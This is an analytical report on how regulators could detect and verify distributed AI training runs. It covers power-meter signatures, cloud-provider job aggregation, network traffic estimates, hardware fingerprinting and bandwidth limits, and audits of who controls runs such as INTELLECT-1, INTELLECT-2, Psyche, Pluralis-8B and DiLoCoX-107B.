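Suppose four sites with 1,000 chips each train one model together, and each site holds one replica. The chips within a site share every batch, exchange gradients and wait for one another at each step. If a step takes one second, the site's power rises and falls every second. The replicas exchange results every 500 steps, or a little over eight minutes. Even if this exchange stopped all work for half a minute, a five-minute recording that included the whole pause would still contain four and a half minutes of ordinary training. Slow links between sites affect the pause, not the one-second cycle that the meter detects.

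Each site trains at its own pace in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, but the same reasoning applies as long as the chips within a site stay in step. Detection would be less reliable if they did not. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one asynchronous run, and their programs detected it in 47% to 100% of cases, depending on the decision rule. None of the studies measured a real run across several sites, so this conclusion is inferred from how the training method works.

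Training is harder to detect at small sites. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that each H100 changes the load on the grid by up to 667 watts. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, would therefore produce a swing of up to about 11 kilowatts. That would be obvious in a small building with its own meter. In a 10-megawatt data centre shared by many customers, it would be about 0.1% of the load, whereas the main run accounted for at least 20% in every simulation. Inspectors at a shared data centre would need either a meter on the individual rack or chip readings from the cloud company.

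In the most extreme case, each participant has only one chip, as in Orion-100B. That chip has no others on the site to wait for, and when Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, the training rhythm accounted for only about 0.4% of its power. A chip that waits for data from the internet might show larger changes, but these studies didn't test that. The chip still performs the backward pass and updates its weights, so its own readings or a probe on its cables could reveal training. However, inspectors would have to reach every participant's machine, which is hardly practical for a network of volunteers.

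Even where the meters work, a match between power traces is poor evidence that two sites are training one model. Two unrelated companies with identical equipment could have almost the same rhythm in their power use. Sites in the same run can also have different rhythms. One with newer chips might take a training step every second and the other every 1.4 seconds, and they could still merge their weights every few minutes.

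## Detecting whether separate sites belong to one run

Power meters like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated can't show whether two sites are training the same model, so investigators have to look for the data that copies of the model must keep exchanging. This traffic may show up in cloud companies' records or on the network. Investigators could get much stronger evidence with the operators' cooperation or new hardware.

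### Adding up one customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, proposed a way to find a run that a customer has split among cloud accounts or providers. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network speed and incoming and outgoing data without reading the customer's code.
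- They know who each customer is.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, with identifiers in place of names if necessary.
- Developers want a new model within about 18 months. If avoiding detection makes a secret run take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the rest of the field will have moved on.

Cloud companies already collect most of the measurements. Shared reporting is the weakest assumption because it only partly exists and would require the United States, the European Union and China to agree on a procedure. The method also does not cover developers who train on their own chips rather than renting from a cloud company.

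The first algorithm counts a job as training if the customer declares it as training. Otherwise, it checks whether the job's total computation, its computation per second and the speed of the links between its machines each reach a threshold. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training". The threshold for total computation is set low because the parts of a split run are smaller than the whole. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ FLOP if the legal limit is 10²⁶. They would rather inspect some jobs unnecessarily than miss a training run.

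The second algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs that might be training. It adds up the computation of jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued from the weights the last one produced. It adds up the computation of jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. Finally, it checks combinations of both kinds. It flags the customer for inspection if a total reaches the legal limit, or if the computation per second is high enough to reach that limit within three or four years.

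Suppose the legal limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the rate threshold is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would take just over three years to reach it. For the exchange threshold, Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in a run and then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. A one-terabyte model with 100,000 updates gives 100,000 terabytes, and dividing that by 10,000 gives a threshold of 10 terabytes. One customer has five jobs:

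| Job | Chips | Days | FLOP at top speed | FLOP per second | Data exchanged | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 H100s | 1–100 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 terabytes with B | Potentially training |
| B | 600 H100s | 1–100 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 terabytes with A | Potentially training |
| C | 600 H100s | 1–100 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | None | Potentially training |
| D | 200 H100s, slow links | 101–110 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | None | Not training |
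| E | 600 H100s | 101–200 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | None | Potentially training |

The algorithm adds A and B together because they exchanged more than 10 terabytes. Their combined rate was 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the customer gets an inspection, even though the two jobs performed only a tenth of the FLOP allowed by law. C ran at the same time but exchanged no data, so the algorithm leaves it out. A and E ran in sequence. Their total of about 10²⁵ FLOP is below the limit, and their rate is no higher than A's alone.

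The rate threshold is the most important part of the rule, because a sequence of jobs that each stay below it cannot reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three years, however many jobs there are. But about 1,000 H100s at top speed reach the threshold, so a customer who rented that many for one day would be due an inspection, even for a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist think this is acceptable because few companies can afford frontier training. With the EU's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same rule would flag anyone who rented about 100 H100s, a much larger group.

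A more serious limitation is that the second algorithm starts from a customer's identity. If the customer had rented B through another company, neither company would have reached a threshold. Investigators would first have to discover the common control through customer checks and ownership records. Cloud companies could instead pool their reports and search for jobs that exchange data, whoever the customers are. The published algorithm does not include such a search, although the assumption of shared reporting would make one possible. The search would also have to follow data through intermediaries. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, every site exchanges data with a central synchroniser, so two sites in the same run might never contact each other directly.

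### How much traffic a run produces

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, published enough detail to calculate the traffic of a real run. Each node trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. The software sent 8 bits, or one byte, for each of the model's 10 billion parameters, so a full set of updates came to about 10 gigabytes. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents. With seven minutes as a round figure for the exchange, the average traffic in one direction was

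$$\frac{10^{10}\times 8\ \text{bits}}{(38+7)\times 60\ \text{seconds}}\approx 30\ \text{megabits per second}$$

An average American internet connection, which Rahman says uploads at 57 megabits per second, could carry that. But the traffic was uneven. A node sent few or no updates for 38 minutes, then about 190 megabits per second for seven minutes.

The real figure was probably higher, because the nodes passed partial results around a ring. Scher and Thiergart point out that each node in a ring must send more data than it would to a central server. In the standard version, each of n nodes sends 2(n − 1)/n copies of the update. With 14 nodes, each sends 1.86 copies, which averages about 55 megabits per second.

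Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often or by compressing them more. Jaghouar and colleagues called their interval of 100 steps conservative and considered 500 steps possible. Their 8-bit format had already cut the data to a quarter of its size in the usual 32-bit format, which would have been 40 gigabytes. Rahman's simulation assumes that developers can compress updates about 150-fold with little loss of quality, based on the results of Covenant-72B. Applied to the 40 gigabytes, that leaves about 0.27. If the connection speed and the time per step stay the same, the averages are:

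| Exchange | Data sent each time | Average traffic, one way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per number, every 100 steps | 10 gigabytes | 30 megabits per second |
| 8 bits per number, every 500 steps | 10 gigabytes | 6.8 megabits per second |
| 150-fold compression, every 100 steps | 0.27 gigabytes | 0.9 megabits per second |
| 150-fold compression, every 500 steps | 0.27 gigabytes | 0.2 megabits per second |

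If the replicas had synchronised at every step and sent 32-bit numbers, each node would have needed about 14 gigabits per second.

A larger model produces more traffic. With 500 billion parameters and the same timing, traffic in the first row would rise to about 1.5 gigabits per second and in the last row to about 9 megabits per second. Nobody has publicly trained a model of that size this way, so it is uncertain how long intervals and strong compression together would affect its quality.

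These figures mean that a single run could fall below the exchange threshold in the example above. Suppose replicas of the one-terabyte model synchronise every 500 steps over 100,000 steps. They exchange updates 200 times, and if each update is as large as the model, each replica sends 200 terabytes, well above the 10-terabyte threshold. With 150-fold compression from 32 bits, each update shrinks to about 13 gigabytes and the total to 2.7 terabytes, so the algorithm would not add the jobs together. A one-terabyte threshold would catch them, but copying the finished model from one job to another would then also count as a shared run.

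Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if replicas can train with almost no communication. Their example is a developer who trains a model's specialised parts, or experts, separately and joins them at the end. The calculation suggests that the method could also fail for more ordinary designs that communicate much more than this.

### Whether anyone would notice

Seferis and Fist give several reasons to expect that monitors could detect the exchanges. A frontier model's replicas normally exchange so much data that even a thousandth of it would be a lot. An ordinary training job doesn't need to send data outside its cluster, so one that does is suspicious. The exchanges also happen at regular intervals. Finally, the low-communication experiments they knew of had trained models of at most a billion parameters on four servers, which gave little reason to think the method would work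 for frontier models. Later, larger runs such as Covenant-72B have weakened this last argument.

Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful. They think the volume of data a cluster transfers and the internet addresses it contacts might reveal a split run, but that detection will be difficult unless cloud companies share information, because each company sees only its own part of the run. Still, they refer readers to Seferis and Fist for concrete countermeasures.

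Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as "very low" in effectiveness against both governments and private developers. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, so a monitor can examine only how much data moves and where it goes. In Rahman's simulation, a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP on nodes of at most 16 H100s needs less than 40 megabits per second per node. An operator with spare capacity could also disguise the timing and destination of the exchanges without slowing the training.

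Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about where the chips are and who is watching:

| | Seferis and Fist | Rahman |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | A few large cloud companies | Many small, unregistered sites |
| Who monitors the traffic | The cloud company, for each job | Someone watching the internet from outside |
| Normal traffic for comparison | A training job that sends nothing out | Homes and businesses online |
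| Reduction in traffic | Exchanges 500 to 1,000 times smaller in total | Longer intervals and about 150-fold compression |

On the first three points, both views could be correct. A job that sends 10 gigabytes every 45 minutes would be easy to spot in a cloud company's records if comparable jobs send nothing. But the same exchange would average only 0.03% of the capacity of a data centre's external connection, which might carry 100 gigabits per second. Rahman's comparison with home internet is perhaps too pessimistic, because it is based on the speed households can buy rather than how much they use. Few homes upload at half their capacity day and night for six weeks, though a small office with a server room would attract less attention by doing so.

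The amount of compression is a technical question, and the evidence since 2024 favours Rahman. Traffic monitoring therefore looks most useful in large clouds that keep records for each job, but those records can't help with chips at unregistered sites.

### Telling a shared run from other traffic

Even in a well-monitored cloud, two training jobs can exchange data or contact the same address for innocent reasons. Direction and timing help to separate the possibilities:

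| What the sites share | Main direction of the data | Timing | Effect of cutting the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Both ways, in similar amounts | Throughout training | The replicas become different models |
| Training data | Inward | At the start or throughout | Training stops when the stored data runs out |
| A downloaded starting model | Inward | Once | None after the download |
| A backup service | Outward | Often regular | None unless a site needs its backup |
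| An ordinary cloud service | Varies | Follows demand | That service stops |

The text used for training takes up little space. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, so INTELLECT-1's trillion tokens come to about 2 terabytes. Spread over 42 days and 14 nodes, that is 0.3 megabits per second per node. Exchanging updates used about 100 times as much bandwidth. With the strongest compression in the table of traffic averages, however, the updates would use slightly less bandwidth than the text, so an investigator could not tell the two apart by volume.

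Backups are easier to confuse with synchronisation, because a company may save a copy of its model every hour. Both produce regular bursts of traffic about as large as the model. But a backup service sends almost nothing back, while a replica in a shared run has to receive the merged update before it continues.

Two companies that download the same open model start with identical weights and may use the same training data, so these matches are weak evidence that their sites belong to one run. Their models drift apart unless the companies exchange updates during training. A shared internet address is even weaker evidence, because thousands of unrelated customers may use one storage service.

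Irregular timing can be more informative than a steady rhythm. Two unrelated jobs might both exchange data every 45 minutes, but they probably wouldn't run late at the same times. In INTELLECT-1, some intercontinental exchanges took up to twice as long as the median, and all the nodes had to wait. When a new node joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current weights. If several sites repeatedly paused and resumed at the same unpredictable times, a single shared run would be a good explanation, although investigators would have to rule out a shared network fault. Shared delays would be weaker evidence in a system like Google's, where each site keeps working at its own pace.

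### Fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves

Traffic records show how much data moved but not what it was. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would let an operator prove to an inspector what the data was without revealing the data itself.

A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculates a hash of each group of data packets. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives the same result. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, let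 each side check the other's equipment, so they don't need a processor that both trust.

The inspector does not have to check everything. If the operator has misreported a share p of the records, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An inspector who made 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand, however much data passed through.

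Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The estimate is deliberately high and assumes very inefficient storage, but it excludes the secure facility and the guards and sensors needed to ensure no other connection exists.

The system is meant to show that a cluster did no undeclared work. It could also help identify a shared run, although Cankaya and colleagues do not propose this. After a synchronisation, each site receives the same merged update. If the data arrived in the same form and the devices grouped the packets in the same way, the fingerprints at both sites would match. A match would prove that both sites received the same data, which could also happen if they downloaded the same file, so the inspector would then ask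 the operators to reproduce the training before and after the exchange. If the merged update contained what each site had just learned, and both sites continued training from it, they would have taken part in one run.

A related proposal fingerprints the model instead of the traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Yonadav Shavit's plan for software built into the chips to save copies of the weights occasionally and send their hashes to an inspector. If two sites trained on different data but repeatedly returned to identical weights, as replicas do in ordinary DiLoCo, they would almost certainly be part of the same run. However, small rounding differences could make the hashes differ, and sites that work at their own pace may never hold identical weights at the same time.

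Nobody has yet built the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed. They designed it for clusters that answer users' requests, so inspectors would have to adapt it to training. In the worst case they calculate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could still send out about 40 megabits per second of undeclared data within its normal output, which is more than the 30 megabits per second that INTELLECT-1's updates required. Cankaya and colleagues expect that repeating the computation exactly could reduce the leak to almost nothing.

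### Chips that identify one another

Chips could also keep records of where their data goes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that each have a cryptographic identity and would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. If the chips also signed and stored a record of each contact, an inspector could map which ones had communicated. The map would prove that two chips had exchanged data, but not that they had trained a model.

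Today's equipment can't reliably produce such a map. A server's main processor can detect its own connections but may not have the layout of the whole cluster, and network cards and switches only receive information about the devices directly connected to them. Management software has more of this information, but the operator might be able to tamper with it.

A record of contacts between AI chips can also miss links between distant sites. In INTELLECT-1, each server moved the updates from its AI chips to its main processor and sent them over the internet from there, so such a record would have ended at the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that finding the boundary of one cluster is difficult, and that counting the clusters in a distributed run may be harder. A few compromised devices could also pass merged updates between clusters that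 appear to be separate.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more complete solution. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through. These processors could authenticate one another over any distance and combine their records to certify, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the training method. For a suspected shared run, they could in principle certify which chips contributed to one set of weights. Anyone who trusted the design and the factory could check the certificate.

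The main drawback is how long this would take. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a slower estimate for controls inside the chip, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. Until then, an operator could use older chips that keep no records.

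Even a full map of the chips would not show whether one entity controlled them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts chips in many locations as one large cluster only if a single entity controls them all. Under that definition, five independent universities that trained a model together would have five clusters, even if signed records proved that every chip had worked on the same weights.

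### Limits on links between groups of chips

Instead of recording exchanges, inspectors could make them too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow connections to everything else. This works because answering a text request requires much less data than synchronising a model. They illustrate the difference with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on pods of 128 H100s:

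| Activity | Data per second for each pod |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller | 13.1 megabytes |
| Reading users' text requests | 85 kilobytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |

Under the proposed limit of one megabit per second, each low-communication exchange of about 8 gigabytes would take 18 hours. A pod would have to train for about 10,000 steps between exchanges to keep its chips busy, compared with 500 in the main DiLoCo experiment. If pods instead split the model's layers among themselves, Scher and Thiergart calculate that they would process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

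If the limit worked, inspectors would know that a pod could not have contributed efficiently to a larger run. They would not need access to the operator's code, but they would have to inspect the cables and make sure the pod had no hidden connection. Scher and Thiergart think this is achievable in less than two years, mostly with existing technology.

The limit has to be very low. In an earlier request for comments, the US Commerce Department raised the idea of restricting chips to less than one gigabyte per second of communication outside their pod. That is 8,000 times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest and more than 250 times INTELLECT-1's average traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers limits built into chips speculative and found no published analysis of which speed would prevent frontier training but still allow other scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart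 offer their figures only as an illustration.

Rahman's simulation suggests that slower connections could make a secret run much more expensive. The estimate of $31 million for exceeding the EU threshold assumes that each node has a 100-megabit-per-second connection. At 10 megabits per second, the hardware would cost $2.8 billion. Rahman still opposes a general cap on internet speeds, because a developer with expensive chips could easily buy a faster connection and a cap on every household would be unacceptable. These objections do not apply to inspected data centres, but a limit there would not affect chips that inspectors have not found.

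The bandwidth limit would also hinder legitimate users. At one megabit per second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, and services that produce images or video might not run at all. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to check what passed through, because two pods could synchronise during each opening, though they would have to train for almost 28,000 steps in between.

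## Finding who can change or stop a run from its protocol and keys

Five universities that merge their model weights every hour would leave the same traces of a shared run as five subsidiaries of one company. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out who can change the run's software, who can exclude machines, and who holds the keys that put those decisions into effect. Much of this information is public for the best-known decentralised runs, because their developers publish papers and code.

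### Seven questions in order

The code comes first because, as in the five-party run, whoever controls it can override most of the later answers.

| Question | What answers it | What a false answer would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the code? | Release history, signing key, update settings on the nodes | A public code library with many authors, although nodes install only what one company signs |
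| Who admits nodes? | Admission key, log of accepted and refused machines | "Anyone can join", but each machine needs an invitation from one server |
| Who assigns data? | List of datasets, rule for drawing samples | A random draw from a list that one party can edit |
| Who merges updates? | Merging code, membership list, network records | Nodes merge directly, but one server decides which nodes take part |
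| Who checks contributions? | Checkers' keys, log of rejections | Many checkers with the same owner |
| Who stores the weights? | Access list of the storage account, hashes of saved copies | A model split among strangers, with every piece backed up to one company's account |
| Who can upgrade contracts or move funds? | Upgrade key, payment key, number of signatures required | Five keys under five names, three of them in one office |

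Several of these answers depend on keys. A private key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If nodes accept only invitations signed with a particular private key, whoever has that key decides who takes part, whatever the project's charter says. An auditor can ask the supposed holder to sign a random message. A valid signature proves that they can use the key, but not that nobody else has a copy.

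Some projects require several signatures for important changes. If any three of five keys can approve an upgrade, nobody holding only one key can impose it. But a company that secretly held three could impose any upgrade, and the public record would still show five keys. The auditor therefore has to find out who controls each key.

It also helps to know how soon a change takes effect. Contributors can read an upgrade and leave before it applies if it has to wait a week, but they only find out afterwards if their machines install it within minutes.

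### INTELLECT-1: merging without a server

Peer-to-peer merging removes the central server that averages the updates. Suppose three nodes in a ring compute changes of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to one weight. The first node sends 0.10 to the second, which adds its own change and sends 0.30 to the third. The third adds its own to get 0.60, divides by three and sends the average, 0.20, around the ring. Each node starts this process for a different part of the model, so they share the work equally and none of them collects everyone's full update.

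Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used such a ring, with 30 providers contributing up to 14 nodes at a time. A background program measured the connections and arranged the nodes so that the slowest link in the ring was as fast as possible.

A ring of nodes still needs a list of its members. Jaghouar and colleagues report that every node sent a signal to a "master" store every two seconds, and that the software evicted any node that was silent for six. All the nodes belonged to one private network. The technical report does not say who administered the store or the network. Whoever administered either one could probably have excluded a contributor, even though no central node did the merging.

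The project team also made decisions that a diagram of the ring doesn't show. It added nodes every few days. About 80% of the way through, it changed the training data, raising the share of educational web pages from 55% to 80%, halving the share of computer code to 10% and dropping a mathematics dataset. When four of twelve nodes disappeared at once, the team resumed training from a saved copy of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues present these as their own decisions and mention no vote among the 30 providers.

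It seems that one team directed INTELLECT-1 but could not have stopped the compute providers from continuing the run without it. Each node held a full replica of the model, and the team published the code, the data and intermediate copies of the weights. Some providers may also have influenced decisions from inside the team, since Hugging Face and Arcee AI, two of the companies that gave computing power, had staff among the report's authors.

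### INTELLECT-2: open entry, trusted centre

For its next model, Prime Intellect let strangers contribute but gave them a narrower job. The company improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards successful attempts (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Contributors' machines generated the attempts, which a trusted cluster used to calculate every change to the weights.

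No contributor merged anything, and the trusted cluster alone produced each new version of the model. Yet a measure based on computing power would rate this run as very decentralised, because the contributors' side did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted cluster, or 82% of the total.

The paper calls the contributors "permissionless", meaning that they need nobody's approval. The admission procedure is less open than that suggests:

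1. A contributor installs the software, which checks the machine and sends its details to a discovery service.
2. The machine registers on a blockchain ledger and waits.
3. A central program, the orchestrator, finds the machine in the discovery service and sends it a signed invitation.
4. The ledger confirms the invitation, and the machine becomes an active member.

The holder of the signing key could have stopped the invitations at any time, even if the orchestrator invited every suitable machine and entry was open in practice. The orchestrator also assigns tasks, reads each node's logs and can restart the node's work.

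Contributors could not choose their own problems either. The software calculated a starting number for the random draw:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address}\times\text{step}+\text{submissions so far}$$

A node with the address 7 (real addresses are much longer) that had already sent two files at step 100 would get 7 × 100 + 2 = 702. Anyone who knows the three numbers can repeat the draw and check whether the node picked easy problems. The formula prevents contributors from cheating, but it doesn't show who compiled the list of problems. The project team had selected all 285,000 in advance.

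Each node sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. Trusted validators checked the work by recalculating a sample of these records, up to 100 times faster than the node had generated the text. A node whose file failed the check lost its place in the run and was penalised, so the validators could expel nodes.

Relay servers passed new weights to the contributors' nodes. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting the nodes pass weights to one another, because the nodes would have seen each other's IP addresses and could have attacked one another. Each node compared the hash of its download with one from the training cluster. A match showed that the file had arrived intact, but not that the cluster had calculated the weights as promised.

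The paper acknowledges that the orchestrator and discovery service are centralised and describes a plan to replace them with a peer-to-peer system. That would decentralise admission and task assignment, but it would not by itself affect the cluster that trains the model, so the most important power would stay with whoever controls that cluster.

### Psyche: rules in a contract

Nous Research's network, Psyche, puts the coordinator on a public blockchain. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the coordinator is a smart contract (a program that the blockchain's computers run according to its published rules) that acts as the authority on the state of a training run. The nodes exchange their updates directly with each other.

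LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* describes training that proceeds in epochs, or groups of steps. Nodes can join or leave only at the start or end of an epoch. They download the current model from one another or from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. Some nodes act as witnesses and verify the results that others send. If too few nodes or witnesses remain, training pauses until more join. A party that supplied most of the nodes could therefore halt a run by withdrawing them, without holding any special key.

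Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes runs that the contracts coordinate without human intermediaries. That may be accurate for the daily work of starting epochs and counting nodes, but people at Nous chose the training run that the contract carried out. In the same announcement, Nous says it will use the network to train its Hermes 4 model, starting from a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance.

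People also controlled admission at first. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* says that a central process would screen compute providers during the test phase, and that the network would become permissionless over time. Psyche also allows a run to be restricted to trusted participants. Its openness therefore depends on each run's settings and date.

The most important thing to check is the upgrade key. On Solana, the blockchain that Psyche uses, a contract's developers can keep a key that lets them replace its code, or permanently give up that ability. If somebody still holds the key, they can change the contract's rules. Anyone can look up the key's public address on the blockchain, but that may not reveal who owns it.

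### Split weights

Pluralis Research uses pipeline parallelism, so each node holds only a few of the model's layers. The nodes have to exchange a lot of data, which Pluralis reduced by compressing the intermediate results up to 100-fold. Epoch AI reports that the company had trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way by the end of 2025, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers. Outside volunteers supplied hardware for the second model, but an auditor would still have to find out who admitted them and who could change their software.

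Splitting the weights is supposed to stop any participant from walking away with the model. How well it does so depends on how many nodes one party controls. Suppose a model has B stages with k nodes each, and one party secretly owns a share s of all the nodes. If the system assigns nodes to stages at random, the chance that this party has at least one node in every stage is approximately

$$P=\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)^B$$

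With eight stages of 40 nodes each, a party with 10% of the nodes would have an 89% chance of having a node in every stage, and could then assemble the whole model. With 5% of the nodes, the chance would be 33%. The protection therefore relies on detecting Sybil identities, where one party poses as many, or on assigning nodes so that related ones are kept apart.

Whoever assigns the nodes has a more direct way to get the complete model. In the 2026 run that produced Pluralis-8B, the operator of the Authorizer assigned them and could in principle have placed one of their own machines in every stage. If the checkpoints Pluralis saved covered every layer, anyone who could read them also had the complete model, even though no contributor did.

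Splitting the weights can therefore increase central power. Contributors who leave take only a fragment of the model with them, so they depend more on whoever writes the software and keeps the backups. Splitting does give contributors the power to stop training together, because if all the nodes in one stage leave, the run can't continue until others replace them.

A newer design reduces even that power. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give each block of the model its own training goal, so a worker can train one block without waiting for the rest. If no updates arrive for a block, the system continues with the old version.

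Someone still has to publish the current weights, average the updates and assemble the blocks in this design. Toth and Oprisa allow either a coordinator or a group of peers to do this, and they used a coordinator in their test, which ran six workers and three blocks on one machine.

A technical setting can also exclude people. BlockTrain accepts only updates that arrive before a deadline. In a simulation of ordinary internet connections, it accepted 22% of updates under a tight deadline and 86% under a loose one. Whoever sets the deadline could shut out contributors with slow connections without formally expelling them, and the exclusion would not appear in an admission log. An auditor should therefore compare the list of members with the list of updates the system actually used.

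### DiLoCoX-107B and a run by one company

The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) calls DiLoCoX-107B, a 107-billion-parameter model, "the largest decentralized AI model on record". It says it trained the model in July 2025 over ordinary connections of one gigabit per second, using technology it developed with the telephone company China Mobile.

Those facts concern the links between machines. The announcement says a rival model, Covenant-72B, had 70 contributors, but it names no independent contributors to DiLoCoX-107B. It also doesn't say who owned the chips, who could join or who held the weights. China Mobile helped develop the technology, but that isn't evidence that it shared control of the run. The announcement supports the claim that 0G Labs trained a large model over slow connections, but gives no reason to think that several parties controlled the training.

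In March 2026 the company said it had begun to retrain the model in public and would release the weights, the saved copies and a record of the data. It also promised verification by secure hardware, which can show that a chip ran a particular program but not who chose it. Publishing the admission rules and a list of contributors would do more to justify calling the run "decentralised".

By contrast, in a November 2026 run, one company, Core Automation, used two clusters about 9,000 miles apart. The distance did not add a second decision-maker, though an auditor might ask whether Core Automation owned or rented the clusters, since a landlord could cut off the power. DiLoCoX-107B may also have been a distributed run with a known controller.

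### The answers side by side

In this table, "undocumented" means the project's technical report or paper does not include the answer, and "to check" means an auditor would have to get it from the code, the keys or the operator. The answers for DiLoCoX-107B come from the company's announcement.

| Question | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Psyche | Pluralis-8B (2026) | DiLoCoX-107B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
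| Code | Prime Intellect, public | Prime Intellect, public | Nous Research, public | Authorizer checks each node's version; author's key to check | 0G Labs with China Mobile |
| Admission | Project team | Orchestrator signs invitations | Central screening in the test phase | Authorizer | Not stated |
| Data | Project team | Team's list, random draw | Participants can run their own data server | To check | Not stated; record promised |
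| Merging | Nodes, in a ring | None; trusted cluster makes every update | Nodes exchange updates directly | To check | Not stated |
| Checking | Undocumented | Trusted validators | Witness nodes | To check | Not stated; secure hardware promised |
| Weights | Every node, and public | Trusted cluster, with copies to contributors | Nodes or Hugging Face | Split among nodes; Pluralis hosts the saved progress | Not stated; release promised |
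| Upgrades and funds | Undocumented | Run's owner has a key; holder undocumented | Upgrade key to check | Operator can change admission policy; funds to check | Not stated |

The row on merging is closest to what people usually mean by decentralised training, and INTELLECT-1 and Psyche do well on it. Admission is more centralised. In all four runs or networks where the answer is known, a team or a single gatekeeping system decided, at least at first, which machines could take part. The four cases still differ, because a gatekeeper who can only keep machines out has much less power than one who also calculates every update.

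### What an outsider can check

An outsider can read the published code but cannot tell from it whether the nodes run that version. The surest way to find out is to join. A researcher who contributed one machine to a run like INTELLECT-2 could record who signed the invitation, which servers the machine contacted, what program it received and whether it accepted changes automatically. They could also block an update and see whether their machine was removed from the run.

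A researcher who joins a run with one machine can see only part of it. In INTELLECT-2, only the orchestrator could see the contributors' internet addresses, so a participant could not have mapped the other nodes. The operator could also have sent different instructions to different machines. Several researchers would have had a better chance of noticing this if they had joined separately and compared the instructions they received.

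A blockchain keeps records that the operator cannot easily rewrite, such as registrations, removals and contract changes. INTELLECT-2's ledger lists each run's owner and each worker's contributions, but it identifies owners and workers by cryptographic address. Because one person can create many addresses, the more than 800 nodes that Epoch AI counts in that run may not represent 800 independent people. INTELLECT-1's acknowledgements have a similar limitation because they mix well-known companies with online pseudonyms.

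Published weights allow another check. With the saved copies from before and after one round of INTELLECT-1, the same data and the same settings, an outsider could repeat the training and compare the results. A round with 14 nodes of eight H100s took 38 minutes, so the repetition would need

$$14\times 8\times \frac{38}{60}\approx 71\ \text{H100-hours}$$

A university could afford this. A close match would show that the published recipe produced the published weights, apart from small rounding differences. The comparison would also reveal some hidden interventions, such as undeclared data. But it would not show whether the participants were independent, because five subsidiaries of one company would get the same results from the same recipe as five independent parties.

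An outsider usually cannot find out who owns the keys, who can access backups, or what contributors have privately agreed with each other. To learn this, an auditor needs the operators' cooperation or a legal power to demand documents.

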